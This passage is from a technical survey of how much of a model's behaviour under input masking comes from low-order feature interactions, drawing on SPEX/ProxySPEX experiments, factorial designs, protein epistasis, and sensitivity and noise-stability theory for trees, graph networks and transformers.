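Empty cells mark fits that had too many groups to compute. In the shortest reviews, pairs recover three quarters of the variance that an additive model misses, and triples recover most of the rest. Sentiment classification is therefore a low-order game, at least for short texts. In the shortest HotpotQA inputs, pairs add 0.25, triples 0.14 and groups of four 0.07, which leaves 0.16 unexplained.

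That remainder is probably not noise, because scoring a fixed answer involves no random sampling, and for inputs of up to 11 sentences the researchers drew more masks than there are coalitions. Most of it must come from groups of five or more sentences. This is surprising because at most three sentences are enough to answer any of these questions. Redundancy may explain this. If several sentences can each supply the same fact, the game contains an OR, which has effects at every order up to the number of those sentences.

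Here too, the same pairs can look useful or useless depending on how the fit weights coalitions. Faith-Shap, which fits the game under the Shapley kernel, has an average R² of −19 at order two on the shortest HotpotQA inputs, compared with 0.63 in the table. A negative R² means that the fit predicts typical masked inputs worse than a constant would.

An average over many coalitions can also hide a larger group that decides a particular answer. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model should have agreed that one should not pull the lever, but it did so only about 8% of the time. SPEX found a strong negative interaction among four words: the two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a later summary of this work,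 reports that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. This supports the view that the words work together, but because the test changed all four at once, it can't separate the four-word effect from the effects of the pairs and triples within it.

### Why additive fits reach a plateau

Butler and colleagues measured longer inputs in *ProxySPEX*, which introduced a more efficient successor to SPEX. They added a fourth task, in which CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scores pictures and captions from the MS-COCO dataset.

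| Task | Inputs | Players | Value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 20 | 256–512 words | Raw score of the positive class |
| HotpotQA | 50 | 64–128 sentences | Perplexity of the model's original answer |
| DROP | 50 | 256–512 words | Perplexity of the model's original answer |
| MS-COCO | 50 | 60–85 image patches and caption words | CLIP's contrastive loss |

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under the model. The contrastive loss measures how well CLIP matches pictures to their captions among the alternatives. For the two question-answering tasks, the paper's main text lists Llama models with eight billion parameters, but its appendix lists one with three billion, so the exact model is uncertain.

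For each input with n players, Butler and colleagues drew between 2n·log₂n and 8n·log₂n random masks, or 4,096 to 16,384 for a 256-word review. They compared ProxySPEX with the LASSO, a linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, here with one coefficient per player. As they added masks, the LASSO's R² soon stopped rising, while ProxySPEX's kept improving.

This plateau follows from the Fourier decomposition. More masks reduce the error in the estimated coefficients, but no additive model can explain more than the variance share of order one. In SPEX's earlier tests, on inputs of about the same lengths, additive fits reached an R² of 0.62 for reviews, 0.53 for HotpotQA and 0.44 for DROP, which suggests that roughly half of the variance in these games comes from interactions. Low order in these tasks means orders two to four, and scores for single words leave out much of the model's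 behaviour on masked text.

### Three games with complete tables

Fits to sampled masks can miss structure. In their earlier paper on the Möbius transform, Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing games small enough to evaluate every coalition. They used ten inputs for each of three models:

- a boosted-tree model that diagnoses breast cancer from 20 measurements,
- a sentiment classifier applied to reviews of 17 to 19 words,
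- a language model that answers multiple-choice questions about passages of 15 sentences.

For each order, they computed the best approximation over the whole table. Interactions among a few players were enough for a high R² in nearly all cases. For the multiple-choice questions, additive models did almost as well as those with interactions, probably because a single sentence usually contains the answer. With the same kind of players, first-order R² was much lower on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining sentences. The order of a game seems to depend on what the task requires as well as on the network.

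Kang and colleagues also report that a few thousand Möbius terms, out of the 32,768 to 1,048,576 in these games, bring R² close to 1. Finding the best set of K terms is computationally infeasible, so they added terms by group size, smallest first, breaking ties at random. With 18 words, there are 988 groups of up to three words, counting the empty one, and 4,048 groups of up to four. A few thousand terms is therefore about what we would need if every group of up to four words mattered. The result confirms that these games are low order, but it is weaker evidence that they are sparse, because it gives only an upper bound on how many terms they need.

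The choice of players also matters. The breast cancer dataset has 30 features, and the researchers left out ten to make a complete table possible. The reviews are much shorter than most.

### About 200 coefficients

Butler and colleagues needed far fewer terms because they chose them by size. Their method, ProxySPEX, fits a sum of decision trees to the sampled worths and computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. For both the film reviews and the captioned images, keeping only the largest 200 or so coefficients was enough to match the faithfulness of the full set.

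A review of 256 to 512 words has more words than the 200 coefficients, so most words need no term of their own, and the coefficients have to cover both the important words and the groups they form. The captioned images have only 60 to 85 players but at least 1,770 pairs, so most pairs also contribute little.

However, the count is relative to the trees. If the trees explain 80% of the variance, 200 coefficients also explain about 80%, and the count does not describe the structure of the other 20%. That 20% could include many small effects, each too weak for the trees to detect, without changing the count.

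### Strong interactions and their subgroups

ProxySPEX relies on hierarchy, the property that a strong interaction's subgroups are also strong. Butler and colleagues measure it with the direct subset rate, which is computed over the k groups with the largest Fourier coefficients. Removing one member at a time from a group gives a set of smaller groups, and the group's score is the fraction of these that are also among the k. The empty group scores 1, and the rate is the average score.

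In their example, the four largest coefficients belong to ∅, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. ∅ scores 1, and so do {1} and {2}, because removing their only member leaves ∅, which is on the list. Removing player 3 from {1, 3} leaves {1}, which is also on the list, but removing player 1 leaves {3}, which is not, so the pair scores ½. The rate is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 + ½)/4 = 7/8.

Butler and colleagues took 20 samples from the film reviews and the captioned images and ran SPEX until its R² exceeded 0.9. The direct subset rate was above 80% for every list length they tried. They also computed two related measures. The first is the share of groups that we can build up from ∅ one player at a time without leaving the list, which was nearly 100%. The second is the share of groups whose subgroups are all on the list, which was lower and fell somewhat as the lists grew. In the four-group example, these measures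 are 100% and 75%.

SPEX does not search small groups before large ones, so the hierarchy is not a result of the search. But a high rate can be easy to reach. Any list that contains only ∅ and single players scores 100%, so a purely additive game is perfectly hierarchical. Chance can also produce a high rate when there are few players. If a list of 200 for a captioned image with 70 players contains ∅, 60 of the single players and 139 pairs chosen at random, each member of a pair has a 6 in 7 chance of being on the list, and the expected rate is 90%. For a 400-word review, the same mixture would give only 41%. The result for the reviews is therefore more informative than the one for the images.

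Part of the hierarchy also comes from the Fourier basis. An AND has an equally large Fourier coefficient for every subset of its members, so its direct subset rate is 100%, even if no smaller group of its members has any effect alone. The same holds for an OR, apart from its coefficient for the empty group. The measurement does rule out a game made mostly of isolated parities, where a group has a large Fourier coefficient and its subgroups have none. This is useful for a search algorithm, but it doesn't show that the model builds its large Möbius effects from small ones.

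This test leaves out the two question-answering tasks, where additive fits do worst, so it is unclear whether their interactions are equally hierarchical.

### Players inside a network

The players can also be parts of the model, such as attention heads, which move information between words in a language model. Butler and colleagues took 96 heads from three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and defined a coalition's worth as the model's accuracy on 120 history questions when the other heads in those layers output zero. They evaluated 5,000 random coalitions and computed the spectrum from the fitted trees. In layers 1 to 3, the heads acted mostly independently. In layers 30 to 32, interactions made up much more of the spectrum, mainly between heads in the same layer. These shares also come from the trees and leave out whatever the trees did not fit.

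*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* gives more detailed numbers for features from sparse autoencoders. For each prompt, it takes the 16 most active features and keeps or removes their contributions. It covers three language models and six behaviours, such as subject-verb agreement, which makes 18 settings. The fits use 256 coalitions, and the tests use another 128.

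The additive fit is already good in many settings. Its average rank correlation between predicted and actual worths is 0.978. Adding pairs raises the average to 0.996 and improves the correlation in all 18 settings. To check that this improvement came from the pairs and not just from extra parameters, the study replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen triples. The pairs predicted better in all 18 settings.

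Interactions were much stronger when the researchers steered a model with features than when they removed features from its activity. They added combinations of 16 published steering directions to Llama-3.1 8B and recorded its overall response on 1,400 test questions. An additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained. Including pairs reduced this to 39% and raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78. Some of the remaining 39% could be estimation error, and the rest comes from triples and larger groups.

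The same study shows that whether a game is low-order depends on how we divide the system into players. It replaced the 16 feature contributions with 16 random mixtures of them that span the same space and have the same total. The network and the range of its possible states were unchanged, but the additive fit became worse in all 18 comparisons. For subject–verb agreement in the model Mistral-7B, the median unexplained share rose from 2% to 12%. A game that looks complicated may therefore be simpler with a different choice of players.

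Selecting a few players also lowers the measured order. The unselected features stay present in every coalition, so an interaction between a chosen feature and an unselected one is measured as an effect of the chosen feature alone. An interaction among five features, three of them unselected, counts as a pairwise interaction. A study of all active features together could find more high-order structure than these figures suggest.

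### Longer inputs

The SPEX tests on film reviews show how the picture changes when the number of players grows.

| Length of review in words | 8–15 | 64–127 | 256–511 | 1,024–2,047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² of additive fit | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| R² of SPEX | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Average number of coefficients SPEX found | 370 | 118 | 100 | 82 |

The additive fit is worse for longer reviews mostly because interactions account for more of the variance in them. For the longest reviews, Kang and colleagues used about 43,000 masks to estimate at most about 2,000 coefficients, and sampling error at that ratio would lower R² by only about 0.02.

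The fall in the R² of SPEX is harder to interpret. It could come from interactions among more than five words, which SPEX was not set to recover. Kang and colleagues chose that limit because the interactions they found mostly involved fewer than five players, but their search could not have shown the limit to be too low. Many weak pairwise interactions would also lower R². A review of 1,024 words has 523,776 pairs, more than ten times the number of masks, so an ordinary pairwise fit can't show which explanation is right.

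SPEX found fewer coefficients in long reviews but also explained less, which suggests that it missed some, so the lower count is no sign that long reviews are simpler. In the shortest reviews, where it explained everything, it used on average 37% of all possible coefficients. Sparsity is thus a property of the larger games, and there we know of it only from methods that assume it. Kang and colleagues state that SPEX can fail when a game is not sparse. A high R² on fresh masks is still good evidence of sparsity, because a method that looked for the wrong structure would predict badly, but the structure of the unexplained part remains unknown.

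The evidence is also narrow. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets. The ProxySPEX experiments reuse three of them. Apart from the single prompt for GPT-4o mini, these papers report spectra only for models with at most about eight billion parameters.

### Two-level factorial experiments

Engineers have collected similar data for decades in two-level factorial experiments, where each factor, such as temperature or pressure, has a low and a high setting. A full experiment tries every combination. If we call a factor present when it is at its high setting, the measured response is a game. The "main effect" of a factor is the average response at its high setting minus the average at its low setting, which is its Banzhaf value. The interaction of two factors is half the difference between one factor's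 effect when the other is high and when it is low. This is half the Banzhaf interaction index, or 1.75 for A and B in the running example.

Li, Sudarsanam and Frey (2006), in *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments*, analysed 113 sets of responses from published experiments. About 41% of main effects were active, meaning that they stood out from the noise, compared with about 11% of two-factor interactions and a still lower share of three-factor interactions. When both factors had active main effects, about 33% of their two-factor interactions were active, compared with 4.5% when only one did and about 0.5% when neither did. These conditional rates are stronger evidence of hierarchy than the direct subset rate, because they compare pairs that have active main effects with pairs that don't.

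Noise that grows with the size of the group can't explain the decline with order, because every effect in a full factorial experiment, like a Fourier coefficient, averages over all the runs. But the decline in rates partly reflects the larger number of groups. An experiment with seven factors has 7 main effects and 21 pairs, so at these rates we would expect about three active main effects and two active pairs, which means interactions are far from rare.

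Two features of the data favour low orders. First, the study identified active effects with Lenth's method, which estimates the noise from the typical size of the effects and so assumes that most are inert. If most effects in an experiment were real, the method would treat many of them as noise. Second, experimenters choose the two settings of each factor and often keep them close together. A smooth response looks nearly additive over a short range, as does a masked model when the baseline is close to the input.

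### Protein variants and the reference point

Biologists create many variants of a protein by changing its amino acids and measure how well each works. If each position has two options, the original and a mutation, a variant is a coalition of mutations. Geneticists call interactions between mutations epistasis. The usual approach defines effects relative to the original protein, so they are Möbius coefficients with the original as the empty coalition.

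Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The Simplicity of Protein Sequence-Function Relationships*, argue that this choice exaggerates high-order epistasis, because errors in the measured variants accumulate in the coefficients of larger groups. They measure effects relative to the average over all variants, which is the Fourier approach when each position has two options. They reanalysed 20 datasets with a model that adds up the effects of single amino acids and pairs, then applies one simple curve to the sum. The model explained a median of 96% of the variance and more than 92% in every dataset.

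The curve accounts for saturation in the measurements, since a protein that already binds as strongly as the instrument can detect can't score any higher. Including it is reasonable, but it changes what the 96% means. The council of ten, where any six votes carry a motion, has large high-order Möbius coefficients, but the same game can be written as a sum of votes followed by a step at six, and the sum has no interactions. Park and colleagues therefore show that proteins are simple on a suitable scale, but the raw measurements can still contain high-order interactions. For language models, there is a similar choice between analyzing the raw score of a class and its probability.

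In *Protein Sequence Landscapes Are Not So Simple*, Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024) dispute the claim about the reference. They point out that a least-squares fit with all effects up to a given order predicts the same worths whether we express it relative to the original protein or to the average. Only the coefficients differ, since a game has the same highest order in both bases. Their argument is correct for such fits, but the reference does affect predictions when researchers calculate coefficients directly from a few measured variants, or drop the high-order coefficients without refitting the rest.

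Higher-order effects also appear in larger datasets. Palash Sethi and Juannan Zhou (2024) fitted a series of neural networks with increasing limits on interaction order to ten large protein datasets. Additive effects explained most of the variance. Interactions among three or more positions made up between almost nothing and about 60% of the variance due to epistasis. This is compatible with the results of Park and colleagues. For example, if additive effects explain 85% of the variance and higher orders make up 60% of the rest, higher orders account for 9% of the total, and singles and pairs still explain 91%. Someone predicting a typical variant can ignore that 9%, but someone designing a protein with many mutations may not be able to.

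### DNA sequences that need larger groups

Pairwise interactions were clearly insufficient in two models of DNA and RNA. *SHAP zero Explains Genomic Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost* (Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that predicts how well a guide RNA binds to its target and a model that predicts how a cell repairs cut DNA. The players are the 26 or 40 positions of the sequence, each with four possible letters. The paper approximates each model by its largest coefficients in a Fourier transform adapted to four letters, and compares the predictions with laboratory measurements on held-out sequences.

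| Correlation with measurements | Held-out sequences | Additive | With pairs | Sparse Fourier, including higher orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide RNA binding | 1,038 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| DNA repair | 84 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

The squared correlation is the share of variance in the measurements that a set of predictions can explain. For DNA repair, it is 22% with pairs and 55% with the sparse Fourier terms. The size of this gap is uncertain because the test had only 84 sequences and the unexplained variance includes both laboratory noise and the original model's errors.

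Biology gives a reason to expect larger groups of letters to interact in DNA repair. When the same short motif occurs on both sides of a cut, the cell can line up the two copies and delete the letters between their starting points. In the model, the letters GC at positions 17–18 and again at 21–22 raise the predicted chance of a shift in the reading frame, because this repair removes four letters and the cell reads genes in threes. The letters TC at positions 18–19 and 21–22 lower it, because the repair then removes three. A match between one letter and its counterpart is a pair effect, but a match of the whole two-letter motif requires four particular letters at once, so no sum of single and pair effects can reproduce it exactly.

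## How smoothness and model structure limit interaction order

A game picked at random is not low order. If every worth is an independent random number, each non-empty group has the same expected share of the variance, so with 20 players the groups of up to three account for about 0.13% of it. According to a related exercise in O'Donnell's textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2021), a random yes-or-no function of n players has more than a quarter of its variance above order n/2 with probability at least one half. The measured games are very different, so something about the models or their inputs must concentrate the variance in small groups.

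### Limited sensitivity

If switching a single player seldom changes the worth by much, little variance can lie at high orders. Adding player i to a coalition T reverses the sign of every parity function whose group contains i and leaves the others alone, so

v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) = −2 Σ_{S ∋ i} F(S) χ_{S∖{i}}(T)

*Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) gives the same formula without the minus sign, because its parity functions are positive for present players. The parity functions are orthogonal, so the mean square of this change over all T is four times the sum of F(S)² over the groups containing i. Adding up over the players counts each group once per member. A quarter of the total is called the total influence, I:

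I = ¼ Σ_i mean_T [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]² = Σ_S |S| F(S)²

Bun (2022), in *Influence and Stability*, derives the right-hand side in this way. Dividing I by the variance gives the average order of the game, with each group weighted by its share of the variance. An additive game has an average order of exactly 1, and any excess comes from interactions. Subtracting the variance isolates that excess:

I − Var = Σ_{S ≠ ∅} (|S| − 1) F(S)²

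Groups with more than k members enter this sum with a factor of at least k, and no term is negative. Therefore

variance above order k ≤ (I − Var) / k

In the running example, A's marginal contributions are 4, 8, 4 and 7, with a mean square of 36.25. The mean squares for B and C are 32.25 and 3.25. A quarter of their sum is I = 17.94, and the variance is 16.73. The bound on the variance above order one is therefore 1.20, slightly more than the true value of 1.19 because the bound counts the triple's variance twice. At order two the bound is much looser, at 0.60 when the true value is 0.02. *Spectral Concentration and Learning* (Bun, 2022) uses the simpler bound I/k, which at order one would give 17.94, more than the whole variance.

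We can estimate I for a large model without computing any individual interactions. Each sample takes two runs of the model, one on a random coalition and one on the same coalition with one player added or removed. If the average order is 2, at most a third of the variance comes from interactions above order three and at most a tenth from those above order ten.

For yes-or-no games, sensitivity also sets an exact limit on interaction order. Hao Huang proved in 2019 that if, for every coalition, at most s players could individually change the outcome by joining or leaving, then every group of more than s² players has a Fourier coefficient of zero.

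All of this assumes that single switches have small effects compared with the variance. Parity violates this assumption. Its worths are 1 and −1, and every switch changes the worth by 2, so I = n while the variance is 1. Long conjunctions also violate it, but less visibly. For the AND of ten players, I is only 0.0049, but the variance is 0.00098, so the average order is 5 and the bound does not show that the AND is low order.

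Exact-match checks are also not limited to low-order interactions. Suppose a game has three pairs of players, and its worth is 1 if both members of every pair are present or both are absent, and 0 otherwise. This game is the product of three factors (1 + χ_pair)/2, where χ_pair is 1 if the pair's members match and −1 if they don't. The product expands into eight coefficients of 1/8, one for each combination of whole pairs, including the empty one. No single player has a nonzero coefficient, and four of the seven non-empty groups have four or six members, so 57% of the variance lies above order three. A check that two ten-digit binary codes agree, built in the same way from ten pairs, has an average order of about 10.

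### Many players with small effects

Suppose that the worth depends only on the fraction of players present, so v(S) = g(|S|/n) for some smooth curve g. The Möbius coefficient of a group K with k members is then

a(K) = Σ_{j=0}^{k} (−1)^{k−j} C(k, j) g(j/n)

The coefficient a(K) is the k-th finite difference of g at 0 with steps of 1/n. The first difference is roughly the slope of g divided by n, the second is roughly the second derivative divided by n², and so on. In general, a(K) exactly equals the k-th derivative of g at some point between 0 and k/n, divided by n^k, so each coefficient shrinks like n^(−k) as players are added.

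As the number of players n increases, the number of groups of k players grows almost as fast as their coefficients shrink. There are C(n, k) ≈ n^k/k! such groups, so their coefficients add up to about g^(k)(0)/k!, where g^(k) is the k-th derivative of g. This sum is the k-th term of the Taylor series of g around 0, evaluated at 1, and it does not vanish as n grows. Smoothness therefore makes each high-order effect negligible, but their sum at the full coalition need not be.

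The variance behaves differently because it adds up squares. A group's Fourier coefficient is its average discrete derivative times (−1/2)^k. A random coalition contains about half the players, so the average derivative is close to g^(k)(½)/n^k. Squaring and summing over the groups gives

variance at order k ≈ [g^(k)(½)]² / [k! (4n)^k]

Each additional order contributes less than the one before by a factor of about 4n. The table applies the exact formulas to a 100-player game with diminishing returns, v(S) = 1 − e^(−3|S|/100), in which the full coalition has a value of 0.95.

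| Order | Groups | Each Möbius coefficient | Their sum | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.030 | 2.96 | 98.9% |
| 2 | 4,950 | −0.00087 | −4.32 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 161,700 | 0.000026 | 4.17 | 0.008% |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | −0.0000008 | −2.99 | under 0.0001% |

As in the earlier game (|S|/100)², the importance of interactions depends on whether it is measured by variance or by Möbius sums. Here the sums also alternate in sign, and their running total settles at 0.95 only after several more orders.

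The players need not be interchangeable. If player i has weight w_i and a coalition's worth is a smooth function g of its total weight, the discrete derivative of a group is roughly a derivative of g times the product of its members' weights. The variance at order k is then at most about [g^(k)]²(Σ w_i²/4)^k/k!. With equal weights of 1/n, Σ w_i² is 1/n, as before. If a few players hold most of the weight, Σ w_i² stays large, and adding hundreds of minor players does not tighten the bound. This plausibly describes short texts in which two or three words determine the prediction.

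The argument also fails when the derivatives of g grow with n, as they do for any threshold. For a majority vote, the variance at each order can be found from the noise stability, which is the average product of the worths of two coalitions. The first coalition is drawn at random, and the second is made from it by redrawing each player's presence with probability 1 − ρ. The noise stability equals Σ ρ^|S| F(S)², so the coefficient of ρ^k is the total of F(S)² at order k. For a majority vote with worths of 1 and −1, Bun gives a stability close to (2/π) arcsin ρ when there are many voters. Expanding the arcsine puts 64% of the variance at order one, 11% at order three and 5% at order five. About 21% lies above order five, and adding voters does not reduce it. The function g is even less smooth for a long conjunction, where it is 0 until the last player arrives, and for parity, where it jumps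 at every step.

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, apply noise stability to games whose players are training examples. The worth of a coalition is the trained model's margin on one test example, meaning how strongly it favours the correct label over the best alternative. Their intuition is that two random training sets with a large common core should produce similar models, so the stability should be high. They prove that the share of Σ F(S)² at orders two and above is at most

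(1 − h(ρ)) / (1 − ρ²)

where h(ρ) is the noise stability divided by Σ F(S)². Among 1,000 test examples, about 44% had an h above 0.9. This is weaker evidence for additivity than it seems, because Σ F(S)² includes the squared average worth. If ρ was 0.05, the value they give for a companion plot, then h above 0.9 means that the average accounts for at least 89% of the total. Many of these margins may hardly depend on the choice of training set at all. Stability was low for test examples near the decision boundary, where an explanation would be most useful.

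Saunshi and colleagues get a better estimate by measuring the stability at several values of ρ and fitting a polynomial, whose first two coefficients are the contributions of orders zero and one. Subtracting these from the total leaves the part that an additive fit must miss. The number of samples needed does not grow with the number of training examples. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) uses the same procedure to check how good an additive fit can be.

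### Decision trees and additive models

A decision tree asks about one input at a time and ends at a leaf that holds a number. Suppose we mask inputs with a fixed baseline. At each split, the original value and the baseline value lead either the same way, in which case the coalition is irrelevant, or different ways, in which case the player's presence decides. A coalition therefore reaches a given leaf exactly when it contains every player in some set R and none in another set L. The leaf contributes its number c times

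Π_{i ∈ R} x_i · Π_{i ∈ L} (1 − x_i)

A decision tree of depth d has no interaction above order d. The tree is the sum of its leaves' terms, and each term contains only players tested on the path to that leaf, of which there are at most d. For example, if a leaf has value 5 and requires A and B to be present and C to be absent, its term is 5x_A x_B (1 − x_C) = 5x_A x_B − 5x_A x_B x_C, which contributes a pair effect of 5 and a triple effect of −5. Forests and boosted ensembles are sums of trees, so the same limit applies however many trees they have.

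Tree structure limits which groups can interact as well as how large they can be. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, point out that a group's interaction is zero unless all its members appear on the same path from root to leaf. A hundred trees of depth three have at most 800 leaves, so at most 800 triples can interact, out of the 161,700 possible with 100 players.

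Depth often gives a high limit on interaction order, even for small trees. The AND of ten players, for example, is a tree of depth ten with only 11 leaves. The number of leaves gives an approximate limit. A random coalition follows a given path that splits on m different players with probability 1/2^m, so O'Donnell suggests cutting off the long paths. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, cutting every path after 17 splits changes the output for at most 0.8% of coalitions, and the cut tree has no interaction above order 17.

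An additive model has no interactions above the order its designer chose. If each term in the model depends on only one or two inputs, masking any other input leaves that term unchanged, so no three inputs can interact.

These caps hold for fixed baselines and for marginal averages, which are averages of games with fixed baselines. They do not hold under conditional averaging, which gave the model x₁ + x₂ a pair effect of −1.8 in an earlier example. They also apply only to the scale on which the model sums its terms, which for a boosted classifier is usually the raw score, not the probability computed from it.

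### Graph networks and their neighbourhoods

A message-passing graph network works on objects joined by links, such as the atoms of a molecule. In each layer, every atom updates its list of numbers by combining it with those of its direct neighbours. After ℓ layers, an atom's numbers depend only on atoms within ℓ links of it. Many such networks then sum or average the numbers over all atoms and apply a linear formula.

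*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when masking replaces an atom's features by their average over the molecule, a set of atoms can interact only if a single neighbourhood contains them all. Each number the network computes for an atom defines a game that ignores players outside that atom's neighbourhood, so the game's Möbius coefficients are zero for any group not wholly inside it. The prediction is a linear formula applied to the sum of these numbers over atoms, so its coefficients are also zero for any group that no single neighbourhood contains.

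When a two-layer network is applied to a chain of 30 atoms, each neighbourhood is a stretch of up to five atoms. Only 431 of the roughly one billion non-empty groups of atoms fit inside such a stretch. For a real molecule of 30 atoms, Muschalik and colleagues computed every interaction exactly with 7,693 model runs. This reduction disappears in densely linked graphs or deep networks, where one neighbourhood can cover nearly the whole graph.

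The model's structure limits how far apart interacting players can be, and only indirectly how many there are. In a molecule of 21 atoms containing benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms, the largest positive coefficient belonged to the whole ring, a six-way interaction. The model's task was to detect such rings, so this interaction is correct, and no set of pairwise interactions would express it. Opposite atoms in the ring are three links apart, so the network needs three layers for an atom's neighbourhood to cover the ring. The accuracy of one standard architecture on this task rose from 84% with one layer to 89% with two and 90% with three.

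A non-linear final stage removes the restriction. With a small two-layer network after the averaging step, the model performed about as well as the linear version but had interactions between atoms that shared no neighbourhood. Its lower-order explanations were still similar to the linear version's. Several methods for explaining graph networks rely on the unstated assumption that such distant interactions are negligible, which is safe only when the final stage is linear.

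### Transformers and functions that depend on every input

In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, every word can draw on every other word within a single layer, so interacting groups of words are not restricted to a neighbourhood. The known limits concern sensitivity. Most of the theory covers yes-or-no functions of bit strings, and a masked sentence is such a string, with one bit per word marking whether that word is masked. If the function's outputs are 1 and −1, I equals its average sensitivity, which is the average number of bits that change the output when flipped individually.

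*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) gave experimental evidence that transformers favour functions with low average sensitivity. It also notes that a function of only k inputs has average sensitivity at most k, and that the parity of those inputs reaches this maximum. Around the same time, Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer that computes the parity of its whole input, but training failed to find such a solution, so the difficulty was not simply an inability to represent parity.

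Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, argue that transformers struggle to learn functions such as parity because the weight settings that compute them are isolated. They add a tiny random change to every weight and measure the mean squared change in the output. For a transformer that gives yes-or-no answers and is wide compared with its depth, this change is at least about I/n when the input is long enough, where n is the input length and I is the average number of input bits that would change the function's value if flipped. For parity I/n is 1, so even a tiny error in the weights ruins the output on long inputs. Training by small steps is therefore unlikely to find such a setting or stay there. This happens because of layer normalisation, which rescales a word's numbers by their spread. A transformer needs that spread to be tiny to magnify the effect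 of single bits, and small changes to the weights destroy the magnification.

Their experiments trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sensitivity to weight changes rose steadily with length for parity, but was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for majority, copying the first bit and taking the mean. They also drew random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 inputs. When the transformers predicted the remaining outputs, the resulting functions were less sensitive to their input bits than the originals, and the difference was larger with fewer training inputs.

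Since I = Σ |S| F(S)², the theorem penalises functions whose average order is a sizeable fraction of the input length. This is too weak to explain why pairs matter more than groups of five. The parity of ten fixed words in a text of 1,000 has I/n = 0.01, so the theorem barely penalises it. Hahn and Rofin note that transformers learn such sparse functions well. They connect their result with a 2023 proposal by Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues that networks generalise towards functions of low degree, meaning low order. Abbe and colleagues proved this only for simplified networks and tested transformers on three example functions.

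Writing out intermediate results avoids the problem. If the network records the parity of the bits read so far after each step, the next step depends on only two bits, the last recorded parity and the new input. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way and found little brittleness even at lengths of about 300. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) uses this to explain why written-out reasoning helps on parity although transformers can represent it directly. The limits in this literature therefore apply to answers given in one step, which are also what most masking games measure.

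*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer has average sensitivity at most √n, up to logarithmic factors, and so cannot compute parity. Each attention output in such a transformer is a ratio of two linear functions of the bits, so known bounds on polynomial thresholds limit its sensitivity. Majority reaches this limit, so the bound is essentially tight. The paper also constructs a four-layer transformer that computes parity with standard attention and without layer normalisation, so the one-layer limit does not hold at four layers.

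Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, look instead at the sensitivity of each input. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has, at every sufficiently long length, some inputs for which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. A random yes-or-no function has at least one such input with a probability of only about 63%. Parity has none, so a transformer with random weights almost surely fails to compute it on long inputs. The theorem also rules out copying the first bit, which is a purely first-order function. It does not rule out majority, which has variance at every odd order but exponentially many such inputs. The theorem therefore does not separate functions by their order. It also applies only to very long inputs, and transformers in their experiments still learned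 to copy the first bit reliably at moderate lengths.

Estimates for real language models are consistent with the theory. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) bounds the share of Fourier weight above degree 15 on inputs of 256 tokens. The bounds from average sensitivity range from 0.003 for GPT-2 to 0.19 for RoBERTa, and those from noise stability are at most 0.02 for all four models tested. The paper labels these figures as percentages, but they are small even if read as fractions. It measures noise stability by adding random noise to real-valued inputs. In this setting, a term of degree 15 involves at most 15 tokens, but the result describes noisy inputs, not masked ones.

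A preference for low sensitivity can also lead a model to learn the wrong function. If each input bit is sometimes misrecorded, the best prediction from the recorded bits multiplies each coefficient F(S) by ρ^|S|, which shrinks the high-order coefficients most. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) shows that for random functions of a few inputs, this predictor usually has lower sensitivity than the true function. Transformers trained on noisy inputs tend to learn this simpler predictor instead of the function that generated the data. Low-order structure in a trained model may therefore reflect noise in its training data as well as the simplicity of the task.

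### Reaching high orders through lower ones

How hard a function is to learn depends on its other coefficients as well as its highest order. For example, χ_ABC and χ_A + χ_AB + χ_ABC both have order three. With 1,000 players, a learner of χ_ABC alone gets no partial signal and must in effect pick the right triple out of 166 million. In the sum, A has an effect of its own, so the learner can find A first, then test the other 999 players to find the pair and the remaining 998 to find the triple.

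Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, call a function a staircase if its high-order Fourier coefficients can be reached from lower-order ones along chains of growing groups of variables. They prove that a layer-by-layer training method learns such functions in polynomial time on a class of regular networks, which combine lower-level features into higher-level ones in successive layers. In their experiments, standard image-recognition networks with ordinary training also learned these functions. The proof covers only that class of regular networks and the special training method, so it does not establish how transformers behave.

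Staircase functions are an exception to the expectation that training favours low orders, because they can be high order and still easy to learn. They may also explain the hierarchy that Butler and colleagues measured, since groups that can be built up one player at a time meet the staircase condition. But the Fourier basis creates some of that hierarchy by itself, so the measurement is consistent with step-by-step learning but isn't evidence that it happened.

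## Sparse interactions in neural networks: the proofs and the course of training

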